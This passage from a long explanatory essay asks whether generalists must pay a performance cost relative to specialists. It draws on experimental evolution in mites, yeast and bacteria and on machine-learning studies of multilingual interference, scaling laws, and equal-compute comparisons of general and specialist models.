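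A crop pest behaved similarly on one of two host plants. In *Effective specialist or jack of all trades*, Skoracka, Laska and colleagues (2022) kept ten lines of wheat curl mites on wheat, ten on barley, and ten alternating between the two every three generations. They measured how fast each line multiplied over two weeks. On wheat, the alternating lines produced about 46% fewer mites than the wheat specialists after 45 generations of evolution, and 42% fewer after 60. On barley, they multiplied about as well as the barley specialists at generation 45 but produced 24% fewer mites at generation 60. The later test used smaller groups of mites in different cages, so the extra generations may not explain the whole change on barley.

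The alternating mites did somewhat worse on each crop than the mites that specialised in it. Only some of the specialists did worse than the alternating mites on the other crop. Barley specialists did as well on wheat as the alternating mites, probably because their ancestors came from wheat. The alternating mites did better than both kinds of specialist on plants that none of the lines had evolved on. On smooth brome, a wild grass, they multiplied to 2.4 times the numbers of the barley specialists and about 24 times those of the wheat specialists.

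Small experiments can miss rare outcomes. In *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes* (2023), Fasanello, Liu and colleagues followed 448 lineages of brewer's yeast for about 500 generations. Some lived with a constant level of salt or copper, and others with a level that switched daily between two values. For each fluctuating lineage, the biologists drew a straight line between specialists, as in Levins's example, and checked which side of it the lineage fell on.

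Of the 193 lineages with usable data that evolved in fluctuating environments, 104 fell clearly below the line representing a straight compromise between the specialists, 64 were close to it and 25 were above it. Some of those 25 outcompeted specialists in the specialists' own environments. The comparison slightly overstates how well the best generalists did, because it sets individual lineages against the specialists' average rather than against the best specialist.

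The copper results help separate the possible causes. Yeast that adapted to high copper rarely lost fitness in copper-free conditions, so they showed little sign of antagonistic pleiotropy. Yet about half of the lineages that switched between copper levels still fell below the line. Fasanello and colleagues think these lineages had probably adapted more slowly and not yet caught up, as the theory of weaker selection predicts. If so, the gap should shrink in a longer experiment. In Satterwhite and Cooper's bacteria, and in the mites on barley, a gap opened over time, which suggests either a real limit or a lag that builds up while specialists keep improving. On wheat, the mites' gap was about the same at generations 45 and 60.

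### Two sugars and no generalist

Ekkers, Tusso and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-Offs Predicted by Metabolic Network Structure Give Rise to Evolutionary Specialization*, predicted a tradeoff before testing for it in *Lactococcus cremoris*, a dairy bacterium adapted to glucose. A cell burns most of its sugar for energy and uses the rest to build cell walls and genetic material. Galactose enters the cell's metabolism before the building pathways branch off, and fructose enters after them. A cell living on fructose therefore has to send more carbon back towards the building pathways, while one living on galactose has to send more forward to be burned. The biologists expected that a cell could not easily do both.

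Four populations grew on a mixture of the two sugars for about 575 generations. All four split into fructose specialists and galactose specialists, which lived side by side, and none produced a generalist. Theory predicts this outcome when the tradeoff is strong. When fructose specialists become common, they use up the fructose, which gives an advantage to any cell that is good at eating galactose.

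The galactose specialists also show antagonistic pleiotropy. They had almost completely shut down their main glucose transporter. Earlier work had found that bacteria with less of this transporter grow faster on galactose and slower on glucose.

But the limit wasn't absolute. Late in the experiment, a strain that grew fast on both sugars appeared in a population that had been given only galactose. It evolved from galactose specialists, not directly from the ancestor. None of the populations that would have benefited from such a generalist evolved one. The absence of a generalist is therefore weaker evidence of a physical limit than it appears, because evolution takes small steps and each step has to help immediately.

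It is also hard to predict which tasks will conflict. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* starts from the plausible principle that similar tasks interfere with each other less. Leiby and Marx tested a version of this principle by calculating how much the reactions needed for each food overlap with those needed for glucose, but the overlap didn't predict which abilities *E. coli* gained or lost. Fructose and galactose conflicted even though both are simple sugars, because they required opposite adjustments to the same machinery.

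### When tradeoffs appear

Bono and colleagues reviewed 40 such experiments in 2017. According to Visher and Boots's summary, tradeoffs appeared more often when populations evolved in a constant environment than in a varied one, more often when the environments varied in space than over time, and more often in longer experiments.

The first two patterns have a simple explanation. In a constant environment, nothing removes a mutation that would be harmful somewhere else. A population that alternates between the two environments soon loses such mutations and keeps those that help in both or at least do no harm. Populations in environments that vary in space fall in between, because some individuals can stay in one patch. Many of the tradeoffs that biologists find in specialists may therefore exist only because selection never acted against them.

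The effect of time is harder to interpret. Visher and Boots suggest that short experiments may end before tradeoffs appear, because unused abilities need many generations to decay or because populations begin well below the Pareto front. The Stanford yeast began there in Li, Petrov and Sherlock's *Single nucleotide mapping of trait space reveals Pareto fronts that constrain adaptation*. Rich laboratory food can also hide tradeoffs. In *Life-history trade-offs explain local adaptation in Arabidopsis thaliana*, Brachi, Filiault and colleagues (2026) attribute the local adaptation of a small plant in the wild to tradeoffs between traits such as those that govern growth and reproduction.

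*Quantifying the strength of viral fitness trade-offs between hosts*, a 2024 meta-analysis, proposes a scale from hard to soft tradeoffs. A hard tradeoff comes from conflicting physical requirements, so no available mutation improves performance in both hosts. A soft one is easier for evolution to overcome. It can be difficult to tell which kind a population faces without a long experiment. In *Phenotypic plasticity as an adaptation to a functional trade-off*, biologists selected bacteria for both fast growth and swimming towards food, two traits that compete for the same energy. The tradeoff seemed hard, and at first the populations evolved as the biologists had predicted from it. In the eighth week, the bacteria passed the supposed Pareto front, growing much faster while still swimming well. The biologists attribute this to plasticity, the ability of a single genotype to behave differently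 as conditions change.

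## Language models trained on many languages at once

Researchers can tell whether two abilities compete much more easily in a neural network than in a living cell, because they can calculate how each task would change every parameter and train hundreds of networks that differ only in how many tasks they learn. The best-measured case is multilingual training, in which one language model learns from text in several languages and each language counts as a task. Training on one language can harm performance in another (negative transfer) or improve it (positive transfer).

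### How tasks compete inside one network

Language models predict text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model's loss measures how poor its predictions are. After each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows which adjustments would reduce the loss fastest. (Strictly, the gradient points towards higher loss and training subtracts it, but the examples here have the sign reversed.) When a batch mixes two languages, the program in effect calculates a gradient for each and adjusts the parameters by the average.

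Suppose a model has only two parameters, and its gradient is (1, 0.2) for Finnish and (−0.8, 0.6) for Swahili. The gradients point in opposite directions on the first parameter, and their average is (0.1, 0.4). Multiplying a small step by a language's gradient, number by number, and adding the results gives the rate at which the step improves the model in that language.

| | Speed when trained alone | Speed with the average step | Share of speed kept |
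|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.04 | 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.18 | 17% |
| Swahili | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.00 | −0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 16% |

The model still improves in both languages, but at about a sixth of the speed it would reach in each if trained on that language alone. Part of the slowdown comes from averaging the two gradients, which would halve the speed in each language even if the gradients were at right angles, and the rest comes from the conflict between them.

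Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. They point out that conflict alone does no harm, because the average is still the right direction to reduce the combined loss. They expect trouble when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the slope changes so quickly that a step overshoots. If the Swahili gradient were twice as long, for instance, the average would be (−0.3, 0.7), and each step would make the model worse at Finnish.

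Gradient conflict slows training, but it doesn't by itself limit how good the model can become. The limit is the Pareto front for the model's size, where it can't improve in one language without getting worse in another. Capacity interference is negative transfer caused by tasks competing for a limited number of parameters. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) gives the usual explanation: languages can share many parameters, but each also needs some of its own, so adding languages eventually uses up the model's capacity, and small models run out first.

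A shortage of training text can be mistaken for interference between languages. If a laboratory adds languages without adding text, the model trains on less text in each one, and it may be bad at Swahili simply because its training data included very little Swahili. A fair test of interference has to hold the amount of text in each language fixed.

### The curse of multilinguality

In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues at Facebook AI trained models of the same size on between 7 and 100 languages and tested whether the models could tell if one sentence followed from another. Going from 7 languages to 15 helped, especially for languages with little text. Beyond that, performance fell across all languages, which the researchers called the curse of multilinguality. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with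 100.

That experiment mixed several causes, because each new language took a share of both the training batches and the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens a model can read. When more languages share one list, the model has to split more words into small fragments. When Conneau and colleagues widened the model as they added languages, the 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still lagged, which they blamed on the vocabulary. Their final model, XLM-R, had 550 million parameters and a larger vocabulary. It covered 100 languages and was competitive with strong English-only models on English tests.

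In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) separated the causes better. They trained over 10,000 small models covering 252 languages. They kept the tested language's vocabulary fixed and added text in ten other languages without removing any text in the tested language. They expressed each result as the change in the amount of text in the tested language that would have had the same effect.

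For languages with only 1 million tokens of text, training on other languages as well helped. At best, adding ten similar languages had the same effect as adding 33% more text in the original language, and adding ten dissimilar ones had the same effect as adding 22% more. For languages with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion from other languages hurt a model with 45 million parameters as much as removing 63% of the original text, and hurt one with 9 million parameters as much as removing 88%. This may be because a language with very little text leaves much of a model's capacity unused, while a billion tokens can fill a model this small.

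Chang and colleagues concluded that training on very many languages may not be best for any of them, and that a model big enough to avoid the problem would be impractically large. This was a long extrapolation, since their largest model was about a twelfth the size of XLM-R. Translation research had already produced evidence against their conclusion. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, trained models to translate from English into several languages, with Spanish making up a fifth of the examples. The other languages severely harmed translation into Spanish at 11 million and 44 million parameters, did no harm at 176 million, and clearly helped at 705 million. The number of other languages hardly mattered once the total amount of text in them was fixed.

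In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on English and 29 other languages. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, raising the English share above about half increased the loss on the other languages. When they instead kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English, the loss on those languages barely changed, even with 135 billion tokens of English. So at this size, English seems to have hurt performance on the other languages mainly by replacing their text.

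They also trained models with 3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens of English and 60 billion of other languages. Spreading those 60 billion over 400 languages instead of 25 left the English loss unchanged at 2.678. When they gave the smaller languages a larger share, the English loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. These runs don't measure how much sharing the model at all hurt performance in English, because even the narrowest mixture included 25 other languages.

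### A formula for the cost of more languages

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from a model's size and data. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, carried out 774 runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure the curse, they trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of each, and compared them with models trained on one or two. They fitted this formula:

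loss = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the language being tested, and K is the number of languages. L∞ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data were, because text is never fully predictable. The middle term is the loss due to limited model size, and the last term is the loss due to limited training text. The other letters are fitted constants.

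Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that extra languages use up capacity, and the negative ψ means that learning one language helps the model with others, so it needs less text in each. At these values, quadrupling the number of languages increases the size term by about 16% and reduces the text term by about 5%.

They then calculated how to add languages with the least training compute, without increasing the loss on any language. Training on four times as many languages this way takes 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. The table applies these multipliers to an imaginary model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens in each of 10 languages. Training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens.

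| | One 10-language model | Four 10-language models | One 40-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in total | 1 billion | 4 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Training tokens in total | 100 billion | 400 billion | 274 billion |
| Tokens per language | 10 billion | 10 billion | 6.85 billion |
| Relative training compute | 1 | 4 | 3.84 |
| Relative compute per token when running | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The 40-language model takes 4% less compute to train than four narrower models that perform equally well, and it has about a third as many parameters to store. But it takes 40% more compute to run. Capacity interference and positive transfer almost cancel out in training compute. This is a fairly good result for generalists, and it counts against the argument from finite resources.

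The formula describes an average language with plenty of text, which many languages lack. The web collection that Longpre and colleagues used has 2.8 trillion tokens of English but only 770 million of Swahili, so the 40-language model would have to train on all its Swahili text about nine times, learning less from each repetition. Sharing a model is also a greater disadvantage for English than for the average language, apparently because English gains less from the other languages than they gain from it.

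*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer scaling law that accounts for repeated text and covers up to 200 languages. When models trained on the same amount of text in each of 12 original languages, expanding to 200 languages raised the loss on those 12 by 0.080 on average, which is like giving each correct token about 8% less probability. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the increase was as low as 0.014.

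In one case, they took a mixture-of-experts model trained on 50 languages and calculated what it would cost to cover 200.

| What stays the same for the original 50 languages | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| Amount of text read in each | 1.75 times |
| Average loss | 1.92 times |
| Loss on every language, or better | 2.32 times |

Most of the extra compute in this case goes to training on the new languages. Offsetting interference on average adds about 10% to that, and offsetting it for every language adds about a third, though there may be a way to do the latter with less compute. The multipliers are lower than the 3.84 from *ATLAS* partly because the 150 new languages had less text and the model was trained on less of each. When the average had recovered, 32 of the original 50 languages were still worse off, so an average can hide a loss of peak performance on most of a model's original tasks.

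In the largest models in this study, the 200-language mixture at first gave a lower loss on the original 12 languages than the 12-language mixture. The penalty appeared only later in training. Satterwhite and Cooper's generalist *E. coli* also fell behind only later.

### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues also measured transfer between pairs of languages, using models with 2 billion parameters. They trained one model on 42 billion tokens of a single language and another on equal parts of that language and a second one. If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens to reach the same loss, it has trained on just as much of the first language, so the second made no difference and the transfer score is 0. Needing only 63 billion tokens would score +0.5, and needing 105 billion would score −0.5. They tested 80 pairings directly and estimated the rest from how finetuning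 on one language changed performance in others.

English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and French for 16. Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other. But the average score was −0.23 for languages that share a writing system and −0.39 for those that don't, so most pairings involved some interference. Help was often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much help it got back, though pairs from the same family with the same script helped each other more evenly.

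Longpre and colleagues think a shared script helps mainly because the languages can share tokens. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. Pixel models read text as images, so they have no tokens to share, and adding languages in a familiar script did about as much harm as adding languages in a new script.

Similarity matters less once a language has plenty of its own text. Shaham and colleagues found that French helped Spanish more than Chinese did when there were only 118,000 Spanish examples, but the difference faded with 15 million. In Chang's small models, adding similar languages hurt languages with a lot of text slightly more than adding dissimilar ones did. Foroutan and colleagues trained a model on Slavic languages along with a large amount of English, Russian or both. English and Russian worked about equally well until they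 made up more than half the text, and using both worked best.

### Changing the training instead of the model

If gradient conflict causes the damage, removing the conflicting part should help. When two gradients conflict, Yu and colleagues' PCGrad method uses projection to subtract from each the part that points against the other. In the example above, the Finnish gradient becomes (0.46, 0.61) and the Swahili one (−0.15, 0.73), and their average is about (0.15, 0.67). Each language now improves at about 28% of its solo speed instead of about 17%.

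Yet the new average points within about a degree of the old one and is two thirds longer. The training program could get nearly the same effect from a larger step size, which researchers tune anyway. Projection changes the direction more when one gradient is much larger. With the Swahili gradient doubled, projection turns the average from (−0.3, 0.7) to about (0.08, 1.03), so that Finnish improves again.

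Yu and colleagues reported large gains, including more than 30 percentage points on a set of reinforcement-learning tasks, where a system learns by trial and error. Later comparisons were much less favourable. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding up the losses worked at least as well as the special methods, provided that researchers also used standard techniques to stop the network from fitting its training data too closely. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, ran large experiments on language and vision tasks and found no gain over traditional training. Much of the earlier gain may have come from comparison with poorly tuned baselines.

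Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, varied how much conflict a task met during training. More conflict went with worse optimisation, but had little or no correlation with how well the model did on new examples. These methods can therefore remove conflict without producing a better model.

Changing the data mix has worked better. Laboratories often use a setting called temperature to give languages with little text a larger share of training than their share of the data. At temperature T, each language's share of the training examples is proportional to its dataset size raised to the power 1/T. Shaham and colleagues had 51.8 million sentence pairs for Czech and 156,000 for Gujarati. At T = 1, the model trains on 332 Czech examples for every Gujarati one, and at T = 5 it trains on about three.

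Many researchers had used a temperature of 5 by default. In the small models, raising the temperature helped small languages at the expense of large ones. In the two larger sizes, a temperature of 1 or 2 was often better for both groups, so some of the interference reported in earlier studies may have come from a badly chosen temperature. Changing the order in which languages were introduced had less effect. Foroutan and colleagues tried starting with English, or with a few widely used languages, before adding the rest. The other languages ended up with about the same loss whatever the order, and English improved only because the model was trained on more of it.

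### Whether scale removes the cost

In the *ATLAS* formula, the penalty for extra languages shrinks as the model grows but never reaches zero. The published multipliers imply that the exponent α is about 0.45, so a model ten times larger would have about a third of the penalty. The benefit from transfer is in the other term and doesn't shrink with model size. If the amount of text per language is fixed, a large enough multilingual model should therefore outperform a single-language model of the same size. Shaham and colleagues observed this for Spanish at 705 million parameters.

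So a laboratory can escape the curse with a larger model, but the compute it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of languages. A specialist trained on one language with the same total compute might still do better in that language. Longpre and colleagues found some evidence for this. They took multilingual models with 2 billion parameters that had already read 1 trillion tokens, finetuned them on one language, and compared them with new models trained on that language alone. The finetuned models were better at first, but the new ones overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, even though the comparison did not count the finetuned models' earlier training. Longpre and colleagues had no clear explanation for this result.

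Small models still show the curse in recent work. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied models that turn informal spellings into standard ones. Most of the 12 languages available did best in a model trained on one to four languages, and more data didn't make up for the harm from adding others. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) studied training after pretraining and found that extra languages generally helped or made no difference. The only clear decline was on one of the two tasks, in the smallest model, which had 0.6 billion parameters.

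Better training might further reduce the performance lost when languages are added. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents text, needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 therefore takes no more extra capacity than going from 10 to 100. Real models still got worse as languages were added, by an amount that depended on their data and compute. If the proof accounts for the factors that matter in practice, these models are some way below the Pareto front.

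### From languages to unrelated tasks

Languages are a favourable case for a generalist because they have much more in common than tasks such as protein folding and laundry. People write about the same world in every language, so much of what a model learns from French text is useful in Spanish.

The *ATLAS* formula gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose learning one task did not help a model with the others, so that ψ was zero, but tasks competed for capacity as languages do. Four times as many tasks would then need four times the tokens and 1.4 times the parameters, or 5.6 times the compute. Four separate specialists would need four times the compute, so the generalist would need 40% more compute to train than all of them together. If the tasks could not share parameters, an ordinary network would need four times the parameters too, and 16 times the compute. A mixture-of-experts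 model could avoid much of that by running only the relevant parameters.

These figures are illustrations, because both exponents could be quite different for other tasks. It isn't safe to guess the exponents from how similar two tasks look. Mueller and colleagues trained a network to recognise items of clothing in one half of a set of pictures. Training it on the other half as a second task improved its accuracy. When they kept the same pictures but randomly shuffled the labels on the second half, the second task made the network worse at the first.

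## Comparisons that hold data, size or compute equal

A frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its day) may beat a small specialist only because it had more resources. To measure how much performance a model loses by being general, researchers have to give the generalist and the specialist the same resources, but they can't make every resource equal at once.

Suppose a specialist trains on 10 billion tokens of chemistry. If compute is held equal, a generalist that covers chemistry and nine other subjects also trains on 10 billion tokens, of which about 1 billion are chemistry. If chemistry data is held equal instead, and the generalist trains on 10 billion tokens in each subject, it uses ten times the compute. The generalist could easily lose to the specialist in one comparison and beat it in the other.

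*Accordion* (2026) shows that the choice of what to hold equal can change the result. It compares one language model that can run at several depths with models that specialize in a single depth, rather than in a subject. When every model trained on 80 billion tokens, the flexible model nearly matched the specialists. When the models used equal training compute instead, the deepest specialist trained on fewer tokens, and the flexible model slightly outperformed it.

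Researchers also have to decide whether to compare the generalist with one specialist or a whole set. *TwinMixing* (2026) describes a small network that finds both the drivable area and the lane markings in pictures of roads. It has about 434,000 parameters, and a version trained for only one of the tasks has about 411,000. The two-task network scored 92.3% on drivable area, against 92.4% for the specialist in that task, and 33.5% on lane overlap, against 33.2%. A driver-assistance system that needs both tasks therefore gets nearly the same accuracy from the two-task network as from two specialists, with about half the parameters and compute. A system that needs only one task would gain almost nothing by using the two-task network instead of a specialist.

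### The same data in a much larger model

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a general science model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory with Biology-Instruction, a much smaller specialist in DNA, RNA and proteins. The general model has 1 trillion parameters, about 22 billion of which are active for each token. Both models were trained on the same biological data, though the laboratory rewrote the text more fluently for its own model.

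The generalist averaged 52.45 across 21 tasks and the specialist 39.24. The generalist scored 78.14 on predicting how brightly a protein fluoresces, and the specialist scored 2.57. The specialist had apparently barely learned that task, so the result is weak evidence of how well a good specialist could do. The next largest gap was in predicting enzyme function, 72.70 to 19.79. Without these two tasks, the generalist's average lead falls from 13 points to about 8. The specialist scored higher on four tasks, including sorting RNA into families, where it led 63.09 to 34.50.

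The developers credit the generalist's size and its stronger general reasoning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either one, or of the rewritten text, but it does show that a large generalist can get more out of a specialist's data than a small specialist does. The developers also found that mixing scientific and general data could cause negative transfer, so they put different instructions before each kind to keep them apart.

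### Models of the same size

*MoEMB* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of breadth. It finetuned three general models from the Qwen3.5 family to turn images and text into embeddings. Some copies of each model trained on a single group of tasks, either classifying images or retrieving them, and others trained on the full mixture.

| Starting model | Specialists' average score | Generalist's average score | Gap |
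|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 66.9 | 63.9 | 3.0 |
| 9 billion parameters | 70.5 | 68.6 | 1.9 |
| 35 billion parameters, 3.1 billion active | 66.9 | 65.8 | 1.1 |

The specialists outscored the generalist at every size, but their lead shrank as the total number of parameters grew. The gradients for different tasks hardly conflicted, so the researchers attribute the generalist's lower scores to a shortage of capacity. Three models, one of them a mixture of experts, are too few to establish a trend. Still, the generalist with 9 billion parameters outscored the specialists with 2 billion, so a laboratory could have made up for the generalist's disadvantage by using a larger model.

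*UMA* (2025) introduced a family of models that predict how atoms behave in molecules and materials, and found that the advantage shifted from specialists to generalists as the models grew. Among small models without experts, those trained on several kinds of data always did worse than those trained on one. A version with 32 experts roughly matched the small specialists, though the experts also added parameters. Among large models, training on several kinds of data helped even without experts. The large specialists often overfitted, memorising their training examples instead of learning patterns that hold for new ones. A large model can learn everything useful in a narrow dataset long before it runs out of capacity, and the benefit of adding data from other tasks then outweighs the capacity that data takes up.

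### One general model or sixteen specialists

Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple ran the clearest test at equal compute in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026). They sorted a large collection of web text into 16 domains by meaning. They first trained one model on all of it, then made 16 copies and trained each further on a single domain. A router sent each new piece of text to the most suitable copy. The researchers fixed the total number of training tokens, so training the copies on more tokens meant training the shared model on fewer.

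A token of shared training can help in all 16 domains, while a token used to train one copy helps in only one. Splitting is therefore better only if a specialised token improves its own domain more than 16 times as much as a shared token improves the average domain. About one in 16 shared tokens comes from each domain, so the two options would tie if the domains had no effect on one another. Shared training is better until interference between domains outweighs positive transfer.

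A toy experiment shows both effects. A network with 12.9 million parameters had to memorise two phone books, each with 80,000 random names and numbers. When the books were identical, training one network on both throughout was always better. When they shared half their entries or none, a single network couldn't hold everything. In those cases, if training was limited, the best plan was to use the first 20 to 40% of it to train one network on both books, then train a separate copy of the network on each. Some shared training helped even when the books had no entries in common, presumably because every entry had the same format.

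The language models behaved similarly. Splitting into specialists beat general training only above a certain training budget, and that threshold rose with model size. At 1.3 billion parameters and 120 to 360 billion total tokens, specialists trained from scratch on a sixteenth of the tokens each (7.5 to 22.5 billion) did much worse than one general model. At 125 million parameters, skipping shared training altogether worked best, because a model that small soon learned as much as it could hold.

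Seto and colleagues gave several models the compute needed to train a model with 6.7 billion parameters on about 140 billion tokens. Sets of specialists answered general test questions 1.5 to 2% better than one general model of the same size. Specialists with 2.7 billion parameters each also did 0.6% better than a general model with 6.7 billion, but those with 1.3 billion did worse than it. The specialists' advantage was larger in predicting specialised text, especially law and scientific papers.

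This test equalises training compute but not storage, because 16 copies have 16 times as many parameters as one model. When the researchers kept only the seven copies most relevant to the test questions, accuracy fell by roughly 0.5 to 1 point. The copies and their router together are also arguably a generalist, of a kind that Goldfeder and colleagues allow for when they mention routing.

A specialist could devote all its training data and model capacity to one domain. *Multimodality as Supervision* tests this case with vision models in simulated houses. It kept model size and the number of pretraining images fixed while replacing more and more images of one house with images of similar houses. This added breadth lowered performance in the original house but raised it in 100 unseen houses. Even images from 3,000 similar houses didn't match pretraining in the original house itself.

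### Specialists that depend on general training

The same vision researchers had more trouble beating generalists when they pretrained a specialist only on sensor data from its own surroundings. It did not consistently match DINOv2, a general vision model pretrained on 142 million internet images. They then also trained it to reproduce the outputs of several large pretrained networks on pictures of those surroundings. The table compares same-sized models in real rooms on segmentation (marking out objects) and detection (locating them).

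| Model | Segmentation score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, general | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| 4M-21, general | 27.6 | 25.9 |
| Specialist taught partly by pretrained networks | 34.5 | 31.5 |
| 4M-21 with further training in the rooms | 36.4 | 35.8 |

The specialist beat both generalists, but it had indirectly learned from the same kind of data as they had. A generalist that had trained further in the rooms did best of all.

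General data also helped the specialist models in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, which were trained on text from their domain during both pretraining and finetuning. Each model had a pretraining budget of 200 billion tokens. The table shows how much the models benefited from including domain text in pretraining. Its last column shows how much of the gap between a model with 1 billion parameters and a conventionally pretrained one with 3 billion this closed.

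| Domain | Reduction in loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The best specialist in this experiment needed a lot of data from outside its specialty. At least 95% of the pretraining data was still general, and adding specialised data had little effect on how well the models predicted general text before finetuning. Each specialised collection had only about 300 million tokens, so a model trained on nothing else would soon have memorised it, and general text slowed this down. A model that had already gone through the music 33 times during pretraining overfitted less in finetuning than one seeing it for the first time.

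### Matched models for medical images

Medical imaging has many pairs of generalist and specialist models. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared general models for pictures and text with medical models from the same family, such as Gemma 3 (4.3 billion parameters) and MedGemma (5.0 billion). They also finetuned some models for a particular task, leaving most of the parameters unchanged. The table gives the average differences on a scale from 0 to 1.

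| Comparison | Diagnosis | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model adapted | Medical ahead by 0.04 (not significant) | Medical ahead by 0.07 |
| Only the general model adapted | General ahead by 0.18 | General ahead by 0.09 |
| Both adapted, on unfamiliar kinds of image | General ahead by 0.05 (not significant) | General ahead by 0.06 |

General models had their largest leads in tests where only they had trained on the task. Those results are useful to a hospital that can adapt a model itself, but they don't compare the models on equal budgets. When both kinds of model received the same adaptation, the tests used types of images that the medical models had seldom or never seen. The fairest test of peak performance would adapt both models and use the images that the medical model specialises in, but the study's main comparisons don't include such a test.

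The matching was also imperfect. One medical model, MedSigLIP, is more than four times as large as its general counterpart. Several medical models were general models given further medical training, so they had used more data and compute in total. This makes it more impressive that the general models came so close in diagnosis without adaptation.

*When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) held the finetuning procedure fixed instead. It compared RETFound, a family of 303-million-parameter models pretrained on retinal images, with general vision models of 27 to 29 million parameters pretrained on everyday photographs. A general model did best on three of four tasks. The best accuracy from a general model was 97.96% against RETFound's 97.29% on one type of eye scan, and 99.24% against 99.06% on diabetic swelling of the retina. The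 second gap equals at most about four images in the whole dataset of 2,264. RETFound did best on the hardest task, grading diabetic damage into five levels, with 71.15% accuracy.

The near-ties count against specialised pretraining because the specialists had about ten times as many parameters. But the two groups also differed in design and in how they learned from their pretraining images, so the study can't isolate the effect of breadth. Networks trained only on the target images, without any pretraining, trailed the pretrained ones by 5 to 18 percentage points on average.

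### Specialists without pretraining

In other fields, small models with no pretraining have done better. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compared foundation models for genomics, satellite images and time series with simple models trained only on the target task. The foundation models were each pretrained on data from their own field, which made them broader than a model for one task but narrower than a general language model.

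In genomics, an automatic search chose and tuned a small network for each of 18 tasks. These networks had at most 10.5 million parameters and an average score of 0.761, compared with 0.725 for the best foundation model and 0.697 for one with 2.5 billion parameters. In forecasting, a tuned linear method that predicts the next value from a weighted sum of earlier ones matched or beat every open-source foundation model tested. It used at most a ten-thousandth of their parameters and data.

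Newer foundation models may well do better, but the study shows that a fair comparison must also account for tuning. Without the search, standard versions of the same small networks averaged only 0.68 and 0.69 in genomics, below the best foundation models. Many developers had compared their foundation models only with other foundation models, which hid how well a carefully tuned specialist could do. The study may be biased the other way, because Xu and colleagues took the foundation models' genomics scores from earlier work and tuned only their own networks.

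### When a generalist can match every specialist

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* proves that a generalist with no excess loss matches every specialist. A model can eliminate excess loss only if it has enough capacity to make every distinction between situations that any of the tasks requires.

For example, suppose a model is given four equally common animals: a cow (big and tame), a bear (big and wild), a hen (small and tame) and a wren (small and wild). One task is to classify them as big or small, and the other is to classify them as tame or wild. The model's capacity limits how many groups it can sort the animals into, and it treats all animals in a group alike. The table gives its excess loss in bits, where 0 means it always answers correctly and 1 means it guesses at random.

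| Groups | Size | Tameness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow; bear; hen; wren | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow and bear; hen and wren | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cow and hen; bear and wren | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cow; bear, hen and wren | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With four groups, one model matches both specialists. With two, a specialist can still be perfect at its own task, but no generalist can be perfect at both. The model that divides its errors evenly does worse on average than a model that ignores one of the tasks. The paper proves more generally that if every model of a given kind has to merge some situations that the tasks distinguish, all of them have some excess loss on the mixture.

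A larger model can still have this problem, because broader training data can also increase the number of distinctions it has to make. Enough capacity doesn't guarantee success either. The theorem assumes that a model makes the best possible predictions from the distinctions it has, and training may not produce such a model. The theorem also sets no limit on data or compute, so it can't be used to predict which model would perform better with a fixed amount of either.

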